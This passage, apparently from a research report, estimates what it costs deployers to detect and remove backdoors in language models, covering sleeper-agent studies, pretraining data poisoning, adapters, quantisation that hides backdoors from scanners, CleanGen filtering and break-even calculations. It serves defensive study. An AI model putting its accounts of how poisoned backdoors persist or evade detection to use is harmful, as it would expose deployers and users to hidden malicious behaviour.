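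However, this training takes little compute. If each of 256 examples is 300 tokens long, training a 14-billion-parameter model on them takes about 6.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs by the 6ND rule. A processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second would need about 16 seconds. Training on the 4,096 examples that failed to remove the unknown backdoor would take about four minutes. At this size, the defender's main problem is not knowing the trigger, and Canale's figures do not include the work of finding it.

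Training settings can also affect how much training is needed to remove a backdoor more than a moderate difference in model size. In the replication of *Sleeper Agents*, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 updates at one learning rate. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many. Canale used the same learning rate at every size, which makes the comparison simple, but that rate may suit some sizes better than others. Some of the failures without the trigger might therefore be due to the settings rather than the size.

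### From small models to frontier models

Hu and colleagues trained models of three sizes, the largest less than seven times the size of the smallest. Attack success rose with size and had not levelled off, so they expect frontier models, which are orders of magnitude larger, to be at least as vulnerable. They acknowledge that confirming this would take more pretraining compute than they had.

The size of the training dataset also matters. Each of their models trained on about 100 million poisoned tokens. To poison the same share of a 15-trillion-token dataset, an attacker would need 15 billion tokens, which is unlikely to be practical. With only 100 million, the share would fall to 0.0007%. The attack might still work if success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share, as Souly and colleagues found, but they tested a much simpler behaviour and no model above 13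 billion parameters.

An experiment with less poison does not settle the question. Hu and colleagues lowered the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 0.0005% for the rare-string trigger on their largest model, and attack success fell from 20% to 1.4% in single runs. Total data stayed the same, so the number of poisoned documents fell along with their share.

Production training also differs in that many developers now add a stage of high-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and Hu and colleagues do not know how that stage would affect a backdoor. Their backdoor produced one fixed command, and they did not test whether a model could learn an equally durable backdoor that adds subtle flaws suited to each program it edits.

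Results so far show no consistent relationship between model size and how hard backdoors are to remove. The largest Claude models in *Sleeper Agents* kept their backdoors best under reinforcement learning, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama models lost theirs more readily than the 8-billion-parameter ones under supervised fine-tuning. In Canale's pilot, blind training worked on a middle-sized model but failed on smaller and larger ones. A better test would start with backdoors of equal strength at every size, tune the learning rate for each model, and continue training long enough for most runs to remove the backdoor.

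## What do these defences cost the organisation that deploys a model?

A developer can weigh the cost of a defence against what it spent on pretraining, but a deployer that downloads the model has to pay for the defence from its running budget. That budget depends on the deployer's customers, not on the model's parameter count. A defence that needs more compute on a larger model therefore takes up more of the budget, even if that compute is a smaller fraction of what pretraining used.

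An H100, a widely rented Nvidia processor, can sustain about the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second assumed above. In mid-October 2026 an index of actual transactions put its rental price at $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Pretraining Llama 3 8B would take 500,000 H100-hours, or about $1.4 million at that price. A defence that used 1% of this would cost $14,000, which is minor for the developer. A company that serves the finished model from one H100 pays $24,000 a year to rent it, so the same defence would cost as much as nearly seven months of rental.

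Many of the defences above need far less than 1%. The dummy-backdoor procedure would cost about six cents in compute on an 8-billion-parameter model, and overwriting a known backdoor with 84 million tokens of web text would cost under $8. The larger obstacles for a deployer are usually memory, testing and lack of access to the weights, the training data or the trigger.

The law firm Cooley warns in *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) that a company that runs an open-weight model itself may have no indemnity from a provider if the model produces harmful or inaccurate answers. A company that rents access to a hosted model may have that protection, but it can't change the model.

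### How much memory does retraining take?

Running a model with 16-bit weights takes 2 bytes of memory per parameter. Fully fine-tuning it with Adam, the usual optimiser, takes about 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 4 for each of the two running averages that Adam keeps.

Adapters reduce this memory use because the original weights stay frozen and need no gradients or averages. A deployer can also compress the frozen weights to 4 bits (half a byte) each. If the adapters have 0.5% as many parameters as the model and take 16 bytes each, they add 0.08 bytes per model parameter. With the scaling factors that 4-bit storage needs, the total is roughly 0.6 bytes per model parameter.

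The table gives the smallest number of processors that can hold this much. An H100 has 80 GB of memory and the newer B300 has 288 GB. The B300 price of $10.85 an hour is an implied rate for late November, taken from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), so it is not strictly comparable with the H100 price.

| Parameters | Task | Memory | H100s | Cost per hour | B300s | Cost per hour |
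|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Run at 16 bits | 16 GB | 1 | $2.74 | 1 | $10.85 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 128 GB | 2 | $5.48 | 1 | $10.85 |
| | Adapters, 4-bit weights | 5 GB | 1 | $2.74 | 1 | $10.85 |
| 70 billion | Run at 16 bits | 140 GB | 2 | $5.48 | 1 | $10.85 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 1,120 GB | 14 | $38.36 | 4 | $43.40 |
| | Adapters, 4-bit weights | 42 GB | 1 | $2.74 | 1 | $10.85 |
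| 1,000 billion | Run at 16 bits | 2,000 GB | 25 | $68.50 | 7 | $75.95 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 16,000 GB | 200 | $548.00 | 56 | $607.60 |
| | Adapters, 4-bit weights | 600 GB | 8 | $21.92 | 3 | $32.55 |

These are minimum figures. They hold only if the software splits everything evenly between processors without duplicates and the deployer can rent any number of processors, although providers often rent them in groups of eight. The median advertised H100 price, $3.53, is also higher than the transaction index and would raise the H100 costs by 29%.

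Training must also store activations for the backward pass. Storing only one vector per token at each layer and recalculating the rest saves memory, but adds about a third to the compute of full fine-tuning. For Llama 3 8B, with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 values, this takes 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or 0.26 MB per token. The 70-billion-parameter version needs 1.3 MB per token. A batch of 32,000 tokens adds about 8 GB for the smaller model and 42 GB for the larger one. Adapter training on the larger model would then need 84 GB, slightly more than one H100 has, but the deployer can process the batch in smaller pieces to use less memory.

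A running model also needs extra memory to store information about every earlier token in each conversation. Fifty conversations of 4,000 tokens each add about 26 GB for Llama 3 8B and 66 GB for the 70-billion-parameter version, which would then need three H100s instead of two.

The memory required grows in proportion to the parameter count, and for the largest open models it can matter much more than compute. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them on each token. Fine-tuning it takes about as much compute per token as fine-tuning an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model, but the deployer still has to hold the full trillion in memory.

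### Are adapters enough?

Full fine-tuning takes about 27 times as much memory as training adapters on 4-bit weights. Adapters can work well when the training examples match the threat. Xhonneux and colleagues used adapters on 4-bit weights for their continuous adversarial training, and Iwahana and colleagues used adapters to cut the success of several unknown backdoors to 7% or less. Neither team compared its results with full fine-tuning, so these studies don't show whether adapters protect a model equally well.

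On the smallest classifier that He and colleagues tested, training only a low-rank correction raised GCG's success rate by 12 points, and generating the attacks on a smaller model raised it by another 7. Restricting the update therefore reduced robustness more than using the smaller model did, though their correction is smaller than most adapters. In the replication of *Sleeper Agents*, full training also worked better than training an adapter against the most persistent backdoor.

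Another weakness of adapters as a backdoor defence is that they only counteract the backdoor, which remains in the frozen weights. If an engineer later removes the adapter or replaces it with one for a new task, the backdoor may work again. Merging the adapter into the weights prevents this mistake, but later fine-tuning could still undo the defence.

### Does quantising a model remove a backdoor?

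Deployers often *quantise* a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory and time. A common method divides each weight by a scale s, rounds to the nearest whole number and multiplies by s again. For b bits,

s = (largest absolute weight) / (2^(b−1) − 1).

If the largest weight is 1.27, then s is 0.01 at 8 bits and a weight of 0.484 becomes 0.48. At 4 bits, s is 0.181 and the same weight becomes 0.544.

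Such rounding usually leaves a backdoor working. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, tried 4-bit quantisation as a defence on five backdoored language models with 7 billion parameters. Attack success fell on two, from 77% to 62% and from 20% to 14%, and rose on the other three, in one case from 65% to 86%.

However, quantisation can interfere with backdoor detection. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) planted a BadNets patch in two small image classifiers, one for CIFAR-10 and one for German traffic signs. They ran five detection methods on each network at three levels of precision. Only Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a trigger for each class, ever found the backdoor.

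| Dataset | Precision | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32-bit | 90.8% | 99.8% | Detected |
| | 8-bit | 90.8% | 99.8% | Missed |
| | 4-bit | 52.7% | 91.0% | Missed |
| Traffic signs | 32-bit | 96.0% | 99.4% | Detected |
| | 8-bit | 96.0% | 99.4% | Missed |
| | 4-bit | 95.6% | 99.3% | Detected |

Pandey and Ye conclude that 8-bit quantisation defeats all five methods, but four of them had already failed at full precision with their standard settings. The drop from two detections in ten tests to none comes from the fifth method, which worked on two networks before quantisation and on neither afterwards. Pandey and Ye also used fine-pruning only to detect backdoors, by counting dormant neurons, so the experiment does not show whether removing a backdoor works on a quantised model.

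They attribute this to rounding, which they say distorts the loss surface that Neural Cleanse searches. On the full-precision CIFAR-10 network, the reconstructed trigger for the attacker's class had a size of 216, compared with a median of 282. On the 8-bit network, the reconstructed triggers for all classes had exactly the same size, 27.9.

A software limitation may explain this better. The PyTorch function they used normally converts only fully connected layers, and this network has one. The 8-bit layers it produces don't pass gradients back, and a search without gradients would end in the same place for every class. The 4-bit test supports this explanation. It rounded the weights more coarsely but calculated in ordinary arithmetic, and Neural Cleanse still found the backdoor in the traffic-sign network. If this is right, a defender can make the search work again by first converting the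 8-bit weights back to ordinary numbers.

In either case, Pandey and Ye's advice to run defences before quantising is sensible. But the deployer should also test the quantised model, since Sanghyun Hong and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attacker can build a backdoor that stays inactive until somebody quantises the network. A scan of the original would probably miss it. A deployer who downloads only a 4-bit version has no original to scan or compare it with.

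### Which costs come back with every update?

A deployer has to repeat a defence whenever the weights change, whether the developer releases a new version or the deployer fine-tunes the old one. Fine-tuning can undo a defence even when the new data are harmless, as happened when the pirate-speaking sleeper agent was fine-tuned to talk normally again.

Each repetition also requires tests for lost ability. Multiple-choice benchmarks cost little to run. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, and at 700 tokens each, an 8-billion-parameter model can process them in under seven minutes for about 30 cents. But such benchmarks can miss that a model writes worse answers or refuses harmless requests, so a deployer also needs tests in which a person or another model judges its full replies.

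Checking a defended model can cost hundreds of times as much as changing it. The dummy-backdoor procedure takes less than nine minutes, but 200 full GCG attacks on a 7-billion-parameter model, at 20 minutes each, take 67 hours and cost $183 at the H100 price. The attack time was measured on an older processor, so an H100 should need less. The same test on a 70-billion-parameter model would cost about $1,800. Searching for a backdoor by trying 24,000 single tokens would add $22 for an 8-billion-parameter model and $192 for a 70-billion-parameter one.

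Few papers on backdoor defences report running times, so a deployer will often have to work out these costs for itself. Staff time is even harder to estimate. Someone has to choose the settings, read the model's answers and decide whether its loss of ability is acceptable, and this work may cost more than the computation.

### Defences that leave the weights alone

A filter avoids retraining the model but adds compute to every query. If a classifier with G parameters reads the same text that a model with N parameters processes, it increases compute by a fraction of about G/N. A 1-billion-parameter classifier adds 12.5% to an 8-billion-parameter model and 1.4% to a 70-billion-parameter one. The filter's share of the running cost falls as models grow, provided that a small classifier is still good enough.

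In 2025, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported that classifiers for requests and answers, which withstood extensive jailbreak attempts, added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Classifiers are also better suited to stopping jailbreaks than backdoors. An input filter can't detect a trigger that nobody knows, and an output filter trained to spot dangerous instructions may miss a biased opinion or a subtle flaw in a program.

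CleanGen was designed for backdoors and does not require the trigger. It runs a second language model, the *reference model*, alongside the suspect one. For each token x, it calculates

s = P(x) / P_ref(x),

where P is the probability that the suspect model gives the token and P_ref is the reference model's. If s is 20 or more, CleanGen discards the token and uses the reference model's choice instead. For example, a token with a probability of 90% in the suspect model and 3% in the reference model has a score of 30, so CleanGen replaces it.

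Li and colleagues compared this with three ways of changing the weights. The table shows attack success for five backdoors and the average score in the first round of MT-Bench, the conversation test scored out of ten.

| Backdoor behaviour | No defence | Fine-tuning | Pruning | Fine-pruning | CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased answers on a topic | 35% | 26% | 9% | 12% | 2% |
| Inserts a line of code | 45% | 38% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
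| Promotes a brand | 20% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful answers, several turns | 65% | 76% | 21% | 2% | 2% |
| Harmful answers, one turn | 77% | 12% | 83% | 11% | 3% |
| MT-Bench | 5.7 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 5.7 |

Fine-tuning preserved the models' ability but left most of the backdoors working, while pruning halved the conversation score. The developers of CleanGen, a rival defence, ran these tests with simple versions of both methods and about 2,000 training examples, so better settings might narrow the gap. CleanGen's own results are still strong. Attack success stayed at 5% or less even when a different attacker had backdoored the reference model. If the same attacker had poisoned both models, both could produce the same malicious tokens, and CleanGen would not replace them.

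The extra cost depends on how busy the processors are. Li and colleagues measured a 30% increase in the average time per token, ranging from 19% to 50%. Das and colleagues say instead that CleanGen doubles the computational overhead, because two models have to be in memory at once. The two figures are compatible. The suspect model writes four tokens one after another, and the reference model then checks all four in a single pass. If q is the chance that CleanGen replaces a token and k is the number it checks at once, the time per token rises by a factor of

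(k + 1)q / [1 − (1 − q)^k].

With k = 4 and q = 0.05, this gives 1.35. But the reference model still processes every token, and CleanGen discards any tokens that come after a replacement. If both models are the same size, CleanGen therefore needs about 2.2 times as many operations. A lightly used server spends most of its time moving weights from memory, so checking four tokens takes little longer than checking one. On a server already doing as much arithmetic as it can, generation would take closer to twice as long.

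CleanGen also needs a reference model that divides text into the same tokens as the suspect model, and access to that model's probabilities. A customer who receives only finished text from an API can't use it.

### Paying for longer reasoning

A deployer can also give a model more computation for each answer, for example by letting it reason before it responds. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* tested this on models that take both images and text and found that it helps mainly when the model already has some robustness from adversarial training. The paper proposes that further reasoning can help only if the model understands an attacked image well enough to follow instructions about it.

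In one experiment, three related models classified 200 images altered to fool other systems. The models either answered directly in at most five tokens or reasoned for up to 500 tokens before answering.

| Model | Adversarial training | Attacked images, direct | Attacked images, with reasoning | Clean images, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 38.0% | 44.5% | 82.0% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light, image encoder only | 56.0% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
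| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 62.0% | 73.0% | 72.5% |

Reasoning raised accuracy on attacked images by 9.5 points in the model with light adversarial training and by 11 points in the one with extensive adversarial training. The model without adversarial training gained 6.5 points, which did not meet the paper's standard for statistical significance. Larger size did not make up for the lack of adversarial training, since reasoning added only half a point for a 90-billion-parameter Llama model and five points for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

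The effect was clearer when an attacker had the weights and ran PGD. This time, the researchers added computation by repeating a sentence in the prompt that contradicted the attacker's chosen answer. With five repetitions and a large permitted change, the number of PGD steps needed to fool the model rose from 25 to 63 for the extensively trained model, but only from 6 to 7 for the ordinary one.

Extra inference compute therefore can't fully replace changing the weights, because it works best on a model whose weights have already been changed. Light training of the image encoder is a practical way to prepare a model. With reasoning, the lightly trained model was 21 points more accurate than the ordinary one on attacked images but 11 points less accurate on clean ones. Its average accuracy is higher only if more than about 34% of images are attacked (21p > 11(1 − p), where p is the share attacked).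 Few deployers face that many attacks, though one successful attack may do far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

### When does a one-off defence pay for itself?

Suppose a deployer can choose between retraining a model and running CleanGen, and that both would protect it equally well. Retraining costs F for each version of the model. CleanGen adds a fraction o to a daily running cost of R. Retraining becomes cheaper after

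F / (o × R) days.

For an 8-billion-parameter model, the tests above, plus a few hours for training and ability checks, take about 80 hours on an H100 and cost $219. If the work also takes an engineer five days at an assumed $800 a day, F is $4,219. An H100 costs $66 a day, and o is 0.3 if CleanGen adds 30%. For a 70-billion-parameter model on three H100s, the computation takes about 780 GPU-hours and F rises to roughly $6,140.

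| Deployment | Retraining, per version | CleanGen, per day | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, one H100 | $4,219 | $20 | 214 days |
| 8 billion parameters, ten H100s | $4,219 | $197 | 21 days |
| 70 billion parameters, three H100s | $6,140 | $59 | 104 days |

If the deployer changes models every 90 days, CleanGen is cheaper for the small deployment and retraining is cheaper for the one with ten processors. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the two defences cost the same at about 2.4 processors. On a single processor, the larger model breaks even sooner than the small one because its running cost triples while the engineer's time stays the same. Retraining can therefore become the better choice as models grow, even though it takes more compute.

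The result depends heavily on the assumptions. On a fully busy server, where CleanGen might add 116% overhead instead of 30%, the single-processor deployment would break even after 55 days. The example uses no measurement of CleanGen's overhead on a 70-billion-parameter model, and it assumes that the reference model fits in spare memory and needs no testing of its own.

### What does guidance ask of deployers?

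Published guidance concentrates on protecting files and checking outputs. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies advised organisations in *AI Data Security* to track where their data came from and to verify it with checksums and digital signatures. The research organisation RAND recommends isolating the storage that holds model weights and regularly scanning for vulnerabilities in the systems that manage them. These measures can stop somebody from altering a model after the deployer receives it. They can't reveal a backdoor that was already there, because a signature shows only that a file has not changed since someone signed it.

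Cooley advises companies that host open-weight models to add human review, documentation and technical checks of the model's outputs, and to settle who is liable if no provider offers an indemnity. This is legal advice rather than official guidance, but it covers the period after deployment, when a backdoor would cause harm.

A deployer in the European Union may also worry that retraining a model would make it legally responsible as the model's provider. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 set an indicative threshold of one third of the compute used to train the original model. For Llama 3 8B, that is about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOPs. Planting and removing backdoors with the web-text procedure of Bouger and colleagues takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, about 17,000 times less.
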